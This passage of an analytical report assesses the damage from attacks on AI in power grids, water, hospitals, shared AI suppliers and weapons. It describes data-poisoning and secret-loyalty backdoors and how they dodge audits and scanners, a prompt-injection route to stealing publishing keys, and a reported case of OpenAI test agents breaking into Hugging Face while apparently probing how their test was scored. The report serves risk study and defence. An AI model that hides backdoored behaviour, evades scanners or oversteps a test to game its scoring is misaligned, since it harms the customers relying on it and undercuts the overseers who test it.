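Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a grid operator expects demand of 60,000 megawatts tomorrow evening, and its forecasts are normally within 2%, or 1,200 megawatts. An attacker lowers the forecast by another 3%, or 1,800 megawatts. If the forecast was already 1,200 megawatts too low, the grid will be 3,000 megawatts short, about the output of three large nuclear reactors.

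Operators can watch demand rise over several hours, which makes this less serious than a sudden surprise would be. They can respond by starting gas turbines, buying power from neighbouring grids or paying factories to shut down. The likely result is very high costs that evening, perhaps with short planned power cuts. The attack becomes more dangerous if a large power station fails the same evening, because the operator has already used much of the grid's spare capacity.

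False line ratings could do damage faster. If the AI rates a line at 1,200 megawatts when it can safely carry only 1,000, an operator may send 1,150 through it, believing it has spare capacity. Grids can normally survive the loss of any one line, but their safety margin does not cover many lines being overrated at once, which the same false weather data could cause.

Researchers have also misled AI that reroutes power by itself. In *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2021) found that altered data could lead well-trained controllers to make bad decisions on a simulated grid with no human operator. This is a good reason to limit such systems to advising operators, but it gives little indication of how often an operator would follow the bad advice.

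### How a local fault becomes a regional blackout

The best evidence that misleading information can help black out a region comes from an accident on 14 August 2003. That afternoon, an Ohio utility's control-room alarm software stopped working without the operators realising. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected.

When a line disconnects, its power shifts immediately to the remaining lines. These heat up and sag, and if the current gets too high, protective relays disconnect them too. Operators can stop this early by reducing the flow or cutting off a few customers, but the operators in Ohio saw no alarms and did neither. Soon after 4 p.m. the overloads spread beyond the area, and within minutes about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

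The alarm software was not AI, nobody had attacked it, and it did not control the grid, but an attacker who stopped an AI fault detector from raising alarms might leave operators just as unaware of faults. The software failure would not have caused the blackout on its own. It coincided with untrimmed trees and heavy demand, and the United States has since made its grid reliability rules mandatory.

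The relays that spread a cascade on this scale also protect the equipment from damage. *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, a preliminary analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, puts the usual repair time for such a blackout at under 24 hours. Restarting the grid takes hours because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and fans before they can generate any. Engineers start with the few stations that can start without outside power, use them to start others, and reconnect customers in blocks so that supply and demand stay equal. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, the Spanish operator had its network running again in about 16 hours.

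Restoring power takes much longer if the attack has damaged equipment. Manufacturers build large generators and high-voltage transformers for the conditions at one site, so there are few spares and a replacement takes months. A grid can sometimes manage without the damaged equipment by using its reserves, but it has less in reserve when demand is high, so an attack at that time is worse.

A blackout can also last longer because operators don't know whether their equipment is safe to run. In the Lloyd's scenario described below, some areas have no power for up to two weeks, partly because companies won't reconnect healthy generators until they know what destroyed the others. An attack on AI could cause the same hesitation without damaging any equipment. If engineers discover that someone has tampered with the model that monitors their turbines, they may no longer trust its reports that the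 turbines are fine and have to inspect them another way.

### Two estimates of the damage

*Business Blackout* (2015), produced by the insurance market Lloyd's of London with the University of Cambridge, is the best-known estimate of what a large blackout would cost. In its scenario, attackers use conventional malware to damage 50 generators in the north-eastern United States, about 7% of the region's large generators. The grid becomes unstable, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, lose power. Half the area has power again within three days.

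Lloyd's calculated the loss in two ways. The direct loss is mostly business that companies lost while the power was off. The five-year loss comes from a model of the whole American economy and includes lasting effects, such as firms moving elsewhere. The scenario has three versions, and the widely quoted trillion-dollar figure comes from one with 100 damaged generators, not 50. The last two columns divide each loss by 93 million people and the average length of the outage.

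| Version | Generators damaged | Average outage, days | Direct loss | Five-year loss | Direct loss per person per day | Five-year loss per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 3.78 | $60.9 billion | $243 billion | $173 | $691 |
| Longer outage | 50 | 8.08 | $130.2 billion | $544 billion | $173 | $724 |
| Extreme | 100 | 13.83 | $222.8 billion | $1,024 billion | $173 | $796 |

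The direct loss per person per day is the same in every version, so this part of the estimate is a fixed rate multiplied by time. The five-year loss rises faster than the length of the outage, partly because Lloyd's assumed that market confidence would fall by 5% in the standard version, 10% in the longer one and 20% in the extreme one.

To estimate the rest of the five-year figure, Lloyd's assumed that exports from the affected area stop, and that consumer spending and workers' productivity there fall by half. The area has 29.5% of the American population, so losing half of its spending for 3.78 days of a 91-day quarter lowers national spending by 0.295 × 0.5 × 3.78 ÷ 91 = 0.61%. Nobody knows whether "half" is right for a blackout this long.

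Lloyd's describes the scenario as improbable and not a prediction. *Electric Grid Cyberattack* treats Lloyd's conclusions as a plausible starting point but suggests they may be somewhat overestimated, because operators might restore power within a day using reserves and undamaged equipment. If the average outage were one day, the direct loss would be about $16 billion, roughly a quarter of the standard figure. As with the heating attack, the guess about repair time affects the result more than almost any other factor.

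*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which Matthew van der Merwe wrote for the research group GovAI in July 2026, works backward from a loss of $100 billion to the kind of blackout that would cause it. Such a blackout would leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week, which implies a cost of $100 billion ÷ (100 million × 7) ≈ $143 per person per day.

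Lloyd's standard blackout therefore has half as many person-days without power as GovAI's, yet more than twice the headline loss. Most of the difference comes from what each estimate counts. GovAI's $143 per person-day is close to Lloyd's direct rate of $173 and far below its headline rate of $691, which suggests that GovAI's estimate leaves out most of the lasting effects. At Lloyd's two rates, GovAI's blackout would cost $121 billion or $484 billion. Prices have also risen by more than a third since 2015, so the gap is wider after adjusting for inflation.

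The 2003 blackout provides a rough check on these rates. If 50 million people lost power for an average of one day, GovAI's rate gives a loss of about $7 billion, and Lloyd's five-year rate gives $35 billion. An official US-Canadian inquiry cited estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the United States alone. The lower rates fit better, at least for a blackout that ends before firms consider moving.

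### What the estimates mean for attacks on AI

Both estimates concern attacks on the grid's ordinary equipment. In GovAI's estimate, the attackers use AI as a tool, while in Lloyd's they don't use it. The damage figures still apply to an attack on a utility's own AI, because a shop without electricity loses the same sales whatever caused the blackout.

GovAI's conclusions about difficulty are harder to apply here. It found no single technical step that would prevent a $100 billion attack. The main obstacle is coordinating the many different skills needed to attack dozens to hundreds of targets. GovAI estimates that the disruption would be roughly 10,000 times greater than in any recorded cyberattack on a grid. In the best-known case, in Ukraine in 2015, about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, or at most 1.35 million customer-hours. A hundred million people without power for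 a week is 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as much.

An attacker who corrupted a forecasting service used by many utilities would not have to break into each one. But the attacker could only mislead the people who read the forecasts, whereas the attackers in GovAI's work operate the equipment directly. GovAI's work cannot show whether needing fewer intrusions would matter more than having less control over what happens afterwards.

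GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack, but that fear of retaliation or escalation holds them back outside a war. This argument applies at least partly to attacks on AI. If half a country lost electricity, its government would probably want revenge no matter which software the attacker had corrupted. But an attack on AI might be more tempting if it could pass for an ordinary malfunction.

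GovAI also concludes that attacks causing $10 billion of damage appear "qualitatively easier" and may be a more useful level for AI companies to plan around. At $143 per person per day, $10 billion is the cost of 10 million people losing power for a week, or 70 million for a day. The 2003 accident came near this level.

The smaller figure is also more relevant to attacks on AI. Bad advice from an AI system on a hot afternoon might help start a cascade of failures, but an attacker would struggle to keep a grid down for a week with advice alone, especially once operators stopped following it. To sustain the blackout, the attacker would have to break equipment or leave engineers unsure whether they could safely reconnect it.

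### How many people would die

Blackouts kill people through heat, cold, road accidents, generator fumes and the failure of medical equipment. Few of these deaths appear in news reports as blackout deaths. Anderson and Bell, in *Lights Out* (2012), compared deaths in New York City during the 2003 blackout with the number expected at that time of year. They found about 90 extra deaths, a rise of 28%, mostly from disease rather than accidents.

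New York had about eight million residents and most were without power for roughly a day, so the death rate was one per 89,000 person-days without power. At that rate, the blackout in Lloyd's standard scenario would kill about 4,000 people and the one in GovAI's would kill about 7,900. Either would count as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the threshold at thousands of deaths.

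These numbers are very rough. The rate comes from one city on two summer days, and the first day of an outage might be the worst, because people are unprepared, or the mildest, because medicines and batteries have not yet run out. Lloyd's expected some harm to build over time, with heat stress affecting older people as the outage went on and deaths in nursing homes.

In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power stations in Texas, and the grid operator cut off millions of homes to prevent a complete collapse. Many stayed without power for days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, mostly from the cold, and some estimates that compare total deaths with the number normally expected are much higher. The operator was probably right to cut power, since a collapse could have left the whole state dark for weeks, but planned cuts can also kill many people if they last too long.

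### Water

A blackout can cut off water by stopping the pumps, although many utilities have diesel generators and most towns have a tank or reservoir that lasts some hours. Lloyd's scenario includes a chemical spill that makes 10,000 people ill and sewage leaking into a water supply that serves two million. These are imagined events that show how the damage could spread, not calculated estimates.

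An attack on a waterworks' AI could also affect water quality. A large overdose of a treatment chemical would be difficult to cause, because a pump can deliver only so much per hour and some plants feed it from a small tank that holds about a day's supply. Staff can also test for chlorine with a simple kit, and people may notice the smell.

Too little treatment is easier to miss. In 1993, a parasite got through one of Milwaukee's treatment plants and made an estimated 403,000 people ill. More than 50 died, most of them people with AIDS. The outbreak was not an attack, but the city did not warn residents to boil their water until many were already sick. An attacker who made a monitoring model report clean water could cause a similar delay. A laboratory test on a sample taken by hand would expose the deception, unless the utility has cut back on such tests because it trusts the model.

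Utilities can often run water equipment by hand. In November 2023, attackers disabled a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the staff switched to manual operation without interrupting the supply. The staff had only one station to deal with, but according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #80*, cyberattacks hit more than 100 American water facilities in July 2026.

If a utility had to operate 200 unattended stations by hand, and a worker could visit 12 in an eight-hour shift, the utility would need 17 workers per shift to visit each station once. That is 51 workers a day, not counting cover for days off. A utility with 20 field workers would have to choose which neighbourhoods' stations to skip.

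### Hospitals

A hospital that loses its AI is usually no worse off than it was a few years ago, because radiologists can read scans in the order they arrive, though some urgent cases would wait longer. False results are more worrying, since staff may not know anything is wrong. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues altered lung scans to add or remove signs of cancer. The changes deceived both an AI screening tool and three experienced radiologists, so a human check gives little protection when the scan itself has been altered.

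Such an attack could kill a chosen patient, but it is a poor way to kill many people because doctors would repeat scans, take biopsies and eventually notice unusually many healthy people whose scans showed tumours. Shutting down a hospital's computers does more harm at once.

Most of the evidence about shutdowns comes from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied these attacks on American hospitals in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023). About three in 100 hospital patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, normally die during their stay. Among those already in hospital when an attack began, about four in 100 died. The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

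If the extra risk of one in 100 applied to everyone in hospital, an attack would have to affect about 5,000 inpatients to kill 50. That is 25 hospitals with 200 patients each, so an attack on one hospital is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by the standard of the American state laws. Ransomware locks records, laboratory systems and sometimes telephones, so an attack that disabled only the AI would probably be milder, unless the hospital depended on AI for something its staff could no longer do quickly enough.

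An attack on a supplier can disrupt hospital care. In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several large London hospitals. The hospitals' own computers still worked, but doctors could not get test results in time, and the hospitals had to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. One of the hospital trusts later said that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death.

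### What the allied guidance would prevent

The guidance from CISA and its partners is mainly meant to keep AI failures from causing physical ones. The agencies first ask whether a plant needs AI or whether an established tool would do the job. They say AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They also want operators to limit how much any AI can control equipment without a person involved, because problems can grow before anyone notices.

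One of their strongest recommendations is that the plant send data out to the AI but give it no permanent connection back in. An attacker who takes over a maintenance model in the office can then give bad advice, but cannot use the model to reach a turbine. This works well for forecasting and maintenance, but it can't work for an AI that has to send commands, such as one that runs a virtual power plant.

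For AI that does control something, the agencies recommend safe operating limits and a way of returning to conventional automation or manual control when the AI performs badly. Suppose an AI sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks, and a separate controller rejects anything outside 0.5 to 2 milligrams per litre. An attacker who took over the AI could not poison anyone with chlorine, but could hold the dose at 0.5 for weeks, which might be harmless until contaminated water arrived. Because fixed limits prevent only the extreme outcomes, people monitoring the sensors have to catch the subtler ones.

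The agencies therefore suggest training staff to check the AI against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses. An attacker can't remotely falsify what an engineer feels by touching a pump casing. The agencies also want suppliers to disclose any AI in their products and let the operator switch it off. Some of these products need an internet connection for their AI to work, so replacing an old device might give attackers a new route into a plant.

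The agencies acknowledge that a human check has limits, because false alarms from an AI can distract operators and lead them into further errors. An attacker might cause such alarms on purpose, then wait for staff to start ignoring them. The agencies also recommend listing every AI component in the plant, but the list will miss what Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI, such as a public chatbot that an engineer uses to diagnose a fault without telling anyone.

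The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies note that international technical standards for AI are written mostly for office computing. Nobody has tested whether following the advice reduces the harm to plants from attacks on their AI. It probably does, because most of the measures work even if the attacker fools the model.

### Can operators still run things by hand?

Manual operation has worked in real attacks. When attackers opened circuit breakers at a substation in Kyiv in 2016, the operators could no longer see or control the equipment from their screens. Crews drove to the substation, closed the breakers by hand and restored power in about an hour, according to *Electric Grid Cyberattack*. The attackers had also tried to disable the protective relays, which could have made reconnection dangerous, but they failed.

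Governments now want operators to prepare for a much harder test than an hour at one substation. In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative that asks operators to plan to run safely for weeks to months while cut off from other networks. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that operators should assume that the internet, telephones and suppliers may be unreliable and that attackers may already have some access to the plant. The American Hospital Association's *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state cyberattacks* (2026) recommends the guidance to hospitals and notes that it includes practising the switch to manual systems.

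Australia goes further and wants organisations to have physical points where they can disconnect their vital systems from everything else. The country's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), expects that disconnecting will probably force staff to work manually. It also accepts that full isolation may be impractical for organisations with widely scattered sites. Many electricity and water networks are spread out in this way.

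Hospitals have the most experience of working without computers for long periods. In May 2021, ransomware forced Ireland's health service to shut down its systems across the country. Staff went back to pen and paper and kept emergency care going, but they cancelled many appointments. Full recovery took about four months. Older staff remembered how to run a ward with paper charts, but a hospital that has used AI to write its notes and sort its scans for ten years may have fewer people who know how.

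CISA and its partners warn about this loss of skill in industrial plants too, and recommend keeping people trained to work without the AI. Regular practice costs money and briefly makes the plant less efficient, so a company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to hold its exercises on paper. Switching the AI off for a full shift, with the normal number of staff, is a better test because it shows what they cannot do without it.

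People cannot do some of AI's work manually. A dispatcher canph​one 20 power stations but could not call a million homes with batteries. According to CSIS, only recent advances in AI have made it possible to coordinate so many devices in real time. If virtual power plants made up of these devices come to meet 10% to 20% of peak demand, an operator who suspects an attack on a hot evening could switch off the plants' AI and lose that much capacity, or leave it on and hope that the attacker has not finished preparing.

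## What if the target is a model or supplier that many services share?

The waterworks, hospitals and grid operators in the previous section run their equipment separately, but many may buy AI from the same few companies. If one of those companies fails, its customers fail at the same time. Engineers call it a **common-mode failure** when many units stop working at once because they share a model, an update or a supplier.

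Sharing a supplier can make services fail together, even if it does not make failures more common on average. Suppose 1,000 waterworks each have a 1% chance of losing their AI in any year. With separate systems, about ten would lose it each year, usually at different times, and neighbours could lend them staff. If all 1,000 depend on one supplier that has a 1% chance of failing each year, the long-run average is still ten a year. But all 1,000 would lose their AI at once, about once a century on average, and no neighbour would have staff to spare.

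Services that share a model also share its weaknesses, so a trick that works on one may work on all of them. An attacker who breaks into a supplier's update system can send altered software to every customer, whose computers accept it because it comes from a trusted source. A shared cloud service handles every customer's requests in the same data centres, which an attacker can overload or damage.

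Customers may not know which parts of the AI supply chain they share. Thapa and colleagues define this chain as everything needed to build and run an AI system, including training data, model weights, software libraries, hardware and cloud providers. Two hospitals with different AI products may therefore depend on the same underlying model. *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that only a handful of companies make the underlying models and that their training data overlaps substantially. Even rival models may therefore share some weaknesses.

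### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-measured example of a common-mode failure in software was an accident, not an attack on AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting intruders on computers. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, so the fault crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million devices had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate.

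That was less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but the damage was widespread because CrowdStrike's customers include many large organisations. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed procedures, and banks, broadcasters and some emergency call centres lost systems. The insurance analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, with health care and banking losing the most. The worldwide loss must have been larger, since this figure omits foreign companies, small firms and public bodies.

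Withdrawing the update did not repair computers that had already crashed. Many kept restarting before they could download a correction, so staff had to go to each one and delete the faulty file. If that took 15 minutes per device, repairing 8.5 million would take about 2.1 million hours. CrowdStrike said about 99% of its Windows installations were running again by 29 July, ten days after the update. The length of the disruption depended partly on the customer. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main American rivals recovered sooner.

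The $5.4 billion is well above the billion-dollar figure in the American state laws, though much of it was lost business rather than property damage, and far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. An attacker with the same access could have done much more harm by erasing the disks, or by waiting for a day when hospitals were already full.

If an AI model runs in the supplier's own data centre, the supplier could restore an earlier version within minutes or hours, without anyone visiting the customers' computers. For models installed in cars, batteries or industrial controllers, recovery could be as slow as it was for CrowdStrike's customers.

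### The supplier goes offline

If an attack takes a large AI supplier offline, its customers will notice within minutes because their requests fail. An outage is therefore the easiest of the shared failures to detect, and its harm depends mostly on how long it lasts. A flood of traffic might stop the service for hours, while an intruder who erased the supplier's systems could stop it for days.

Physical damage could last longer. ARI reports that Iran struck Amazon's cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. It also notes that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power and depend on the same kind of slow-to-replace transformers as the grid. Even an undamaged data centre can become unreachable, because much of its traffic passes through a few exchange points.

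An attack on data centres might affect people who never use AI. ARI warns that if several large data centres disconnect from the grid at once, the sudden drop in demand can destabilise the region's power supply.

A customer can prepare by practising manual work, keeping a smaller model on its own computers or arranging to use another supplier. Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan may have stopped because they lost contact with the cloud. If so, the incident shows why a robotaxi's fallback has to work without a connection. A hospital that uses AI to write up consultations can fall back on doctors typing the notes themselves.

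Switching suppliers works well for one customer but may not work if all of them switch at once. Suppose a supplier that handles 40% of all requests fails. Its rivals, which handle the other 60%, would need two-thirds more capacity than they were using to take over its load. AI chips are expensive, so the rivals are unlikely to keep enough of them idle for this. They could serve hospitals and utilities first and make other customers wait, much as grid operators avoid hospitals when they cut power, but they would need to know in advance which requests mattered most.

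### Someone silently alters the model

A customer might not notice if an attacker changed a shared model's behaviour but left it running. The attacker could tamper with the weights after an ordinary break-in, or poison the data before training. Poisoning is attractive because developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported the largest experiment on poisoning training data up to that time. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained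 some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They aimed to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough for every size of model tested, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for a model with 13 billion parameters. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be about 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as much text as the 250 documents contained.

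The experiment does not show that a dangerous backdoor would survive in a model that people use. The researchers tested the main set of models straight after this first stage of training, and did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training in which developers teach a model to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

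Producing gibberish is also much simpler than, say, giving a grid operator plausible but unsafe advice. Anthropic says in its own account of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the developer can then inspect the data and the finished model. Anthropic also thinks attackers find it harder to get documents into the training data than to write enough of them.

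Inspecting the data is harder when so little of it is poisoned. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, about one document in 620,000 in the largest model's training text is poisoned. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000 would flag about 155,000 clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones. The developer could discard everything flagged and lose only 0.1% of the data, but this works only if the filter can detect the poison, and a well-written false maintenance manual is harder to detect than gibberish.

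### Models secretly loyal to someone

Researchers worry about backdoors with a fixed trigger, but also about models that secretly serve someone's interests more generally. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a **secret loyalty** as an undisclosed tendency to advance a particular actor's interests, which somebody has deliberately given a model. The simplest version responds to a narrow trigger with a fixed action. At the other extreme, the model judges each situation and chooses how to help that actor.

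Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a limited version by training small and medium-sized open models to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that were not.

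The researchers then audited the models only by talking to them, as an ordinary customer would have to. They tried five techniques 30 times each per model and found nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best success rate was 17%. Telling the auditor what kind of user activated the loyalty, but not whom it favoured, did not help.

The narrowness of the loyalty partly explains these results. An automated auditing agent that knew both the politician and the activating condition still saw the behaviour in only 40% to 70% of its conversations with the main models. The behaviour almost never appeared in versions trained with more ordinary data mixed in. A model that seldom acts on its loyalty is harder to detect, but it also does less to help the politician.

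In the same study, planting the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations, while a simpler backdoor that made a model declare its love for the politician worked every time after 896 training examples. This is some evidence that 250 documents would not be enough to plant complicated behaviour, although the two studies poisoned different stages of training.

Lamerton and Roger had more success checking the training data. They had a language model rate 100 random conversations from each dataset for how worrying they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. They call this a reliable way to find poisoned samples, but one correct detection at the lower proportion is weak evidence, and both proportions are thousands of times higher than in the experiment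 with 250 documents. They also warn that attackers may be able to write data that looks innocent and still passes on the behaviour.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al.) mentions a widely available commercial model that regularly looked up one individual's views before answering some political questions. This shows that a model can favour someone without its users being told, but not that anybody planted a loyalty.

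### Can anyone find a hidden backdoor?

Methods that look inside a model detect backdoors better than conversation with it does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for models whose weights are publicly available. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models poisoned with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context.

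Another approach is to look for signs that a model is about to misbehave, which can be done without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites tests in which such detectors separated harmful from normal behaviour almost perfectly, though only in models that researchers had built for the purpose. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds phrases similar to the trigger. None of the phrases it found for one test model set off the backdoor, but an investigator would learn from them what subject to look into.

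Attackers can adapt to scanners too. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models by examining only their weights. The method failed on all 16 models in which the attacker hid the changes from the scan. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern with defences against prompt injection.

Most customers can't use these methods. AI News notes that Microsoft's scanner needs the model's weights, which a company that rents a model over the internet never sees. A utility that rents its model must therefore rely on the supplier to run the scan, and an intruder inside the supplier may have tampered with the checks as well as the model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a program that screens a model's inputs and outputs.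 AI News also says the scanner cannot repair a poisoned model, so the usual response is to discard it.

The customer can still test each new version before relying on it. A set of 1,000 random questions has about a 10% chance of exposing a fault that appears once in 10,000 requests, but almost no chance of hitting a secret trigger. For important decisions, a better check is to compare the model's answer with one from an unrelated model or an ordinary calculation. A popular model also has many more users who might notice something odd, but if none of them do, the problem may stay hidden until the attacker uses the trigger.

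### Someone hijacks agents that work for many customers

Some suppliers offer AI agents that repair software, answer support requests or manage cloud accounts. These agents need passwords or access keys to customers' systems. An attacker who hijacks the agents gets the same access, and can delete or steal data without breaking into each customer separately.

In July 2025, someone inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, an assistant for programmers whose extension had 964,000 installations, according to ARI. The instructions told the assistant to delete files and cloud resources, but they did not run because the attacker had made a syntax error.

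Attackers also compromised widely used AI packages in 2026. In February, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, another programming assistant, which installed a second AI agent on the user's computer. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. Shortly before, a security researcher had shown that a bug report could mislead the AI agent that sorted Cline's bug reports, which could let an attacker steal the keys for publishing updates. One prompt injection could therefore have led to unauthorised software being installed on thousands of computers.

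In March, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. Developers download it millions of times a day. The altered versions collected passwords and cloud access keys. The attackers apparently got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used on their own code. The altered versions were online for a few hours at most. A developer noticed them partly because a mistake in the malicious code crashed his computer. As with Amazon Q, the attackers' own error limited the damage.

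A more careful attacker could stay hidden for longer. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers trained an agent to send data to an outsider when a hidden condition was met, while giving the user the same answer as usual, so the answers alone would not reveal the attack. The customer's security staff could notice the extra connection in their network records, perhaps within hours if they monitored them closely, but otherwise they might never see it.

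Once customers know about a hijacking, they can cancel the agent's access keys within minutes. This stops further damage but does not recover deleted or stolen data. If an attacker erased the systems of 10,000 customers and each lost $500,000, the total would be $5 billion, about what Parametrix estimated for the CrowdStrike update. Customers can reduce their losses by keeping backups that the agent cannot delete and giving it access only to what it needs for each job.

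### The break-in at Hugging Face

Developers share AI models and data on the website Hugging Face, which makes it an obvious target for anyone who wants to reach many users. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into it while the company was testing their hacking skills. No human attacker directed the break-in. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

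In this case, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. For several days, the public knew about the attack but not who was behind it.

The incident proves that intruders can breach a hub for models, but it is weaker evidence that they could replace a popular model unnoticed. Users can detect a change to an existing version by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with that of an earlier copy. This check would not catch a new version that an intruder published under a trusted developer's name, because there would be no earlier copy to compare.

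### Should governments treat AI as critical infrastructure?

ARI wants the US president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, alongside sectors such as energy and water. A federal agency would then be responsible for the sector's risks and identify the companies whose failure would do the most harm. A 2022 law would require AI companies to report serious cyber incidents, and intelligence agencies would share warnings with them. ARI separately asks Congress for security standards for data centres and money for research.

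CISA uses a four-part test for designating a new critical infrastructure sector. The sector's members must perform a common function, disrupting them would have to debilitate the country, existing rules must be inadequate, and designation must bring real benefits. ARI thinks AI passes all four parts. It cites the small number of model makers and AI's growing role in government, finance, energy and the armed forces, which use some of the same commercial models as businesses.

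The government has turned down similar requests. In 2024 it declined to make space systems a sector, and officials explained that space was already part of too many sectors for a separate one to make sense. It also rejected the bioeconomy because the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. ARI replies that AI has distinctive risks, such as poisoned training data and stolen weights, and lacks the regulators that space already had.

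This answers the objection about the bioeconomy better than the one about space. Other sectors use AI at least as widely as they use satellites, and the agencies that oversee hospitals or power companies know more about what happens when a service there fails. Cloud companies and data centres already fall partly within the existing sectors for information technology, communications and energy. Designation alone would not make any model safer.

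The alternative is to rely on competing suppliers and fallbacks, which doesn't require a regulator to decide in advance which companies matter. A customer with two suppliers can keep working when one fails, and a prompt injection that defeats one model may not work on another, since success rates differed so much between models in Dziemian and colleagues' contest. Competition also gives suppliers a reason to invest in security, because customers can leave after a breach.

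This works only to the extent that the suppliers fail independently. If p is the share of time each supplier is unavailable, and β is the fraction of failures that hit both at once, then:

share of time both are unavailable ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If their failures are independent (β = 0), both are down together for about 32 seconds a year. If one failure in ten has a shared cause (β = 0.1), such as an outage at a cloud company they both use, they are down together for about 53 minutes a year. Shared causes then account for nearly all the risk of losing both, and a deliberate attacker would look for them.

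Individual customers have no good way to measure β, because suppliers rarely disclose everything they depend on. They also cannot tell whether their fallback has enough capacity for everyone who plans to use it. A public body could collect this information and require large suppliers to test whether they could take over one another's most urgent work.

Competition also does not fill the gap in reporting. SB 53's rule on tampering applies only once somebody is hurt, so a company that found a backdoor before then might not have to report it under that rule, even if thousands of customers were using the model. ARI's case for incident reporting and a map of shared dependencies is therefore stronger than its case for a separate sector. Congress could require the reporting and the map through the agencies that already oversee technology and infrastructure.

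## What could an attack on AI in weapons and targeting do?

An army at war is more likely than a waterworks to face skilled attackers, because its enemy is constantly trying to deceive it. Armed forces have also begun to use AI to help decide whom to kill. An attack on such a system could hide tanks from the force using it or send a missile into the wrong building.

### What the AI does, and who decides to fire

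AI can have very different amounts of authority in weapons that look alike. In target recognition, a program marks possible vehicles or people in a video and a soldier decides what to do about them. The US Army has tested such a tool for drones with an operational unit, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. The Army trains the program on pictures of targets in many environments so that it can find hidden and camouflaged ones.

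In Ukraine, both sides routinely use AI to steer drones at the end of their flight. As Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains, an operator chooses the target and the software keeps the drone locked on to it for the final seconds, even if jamming has cut the radio link. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year. In its tests that month, a drone had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls.

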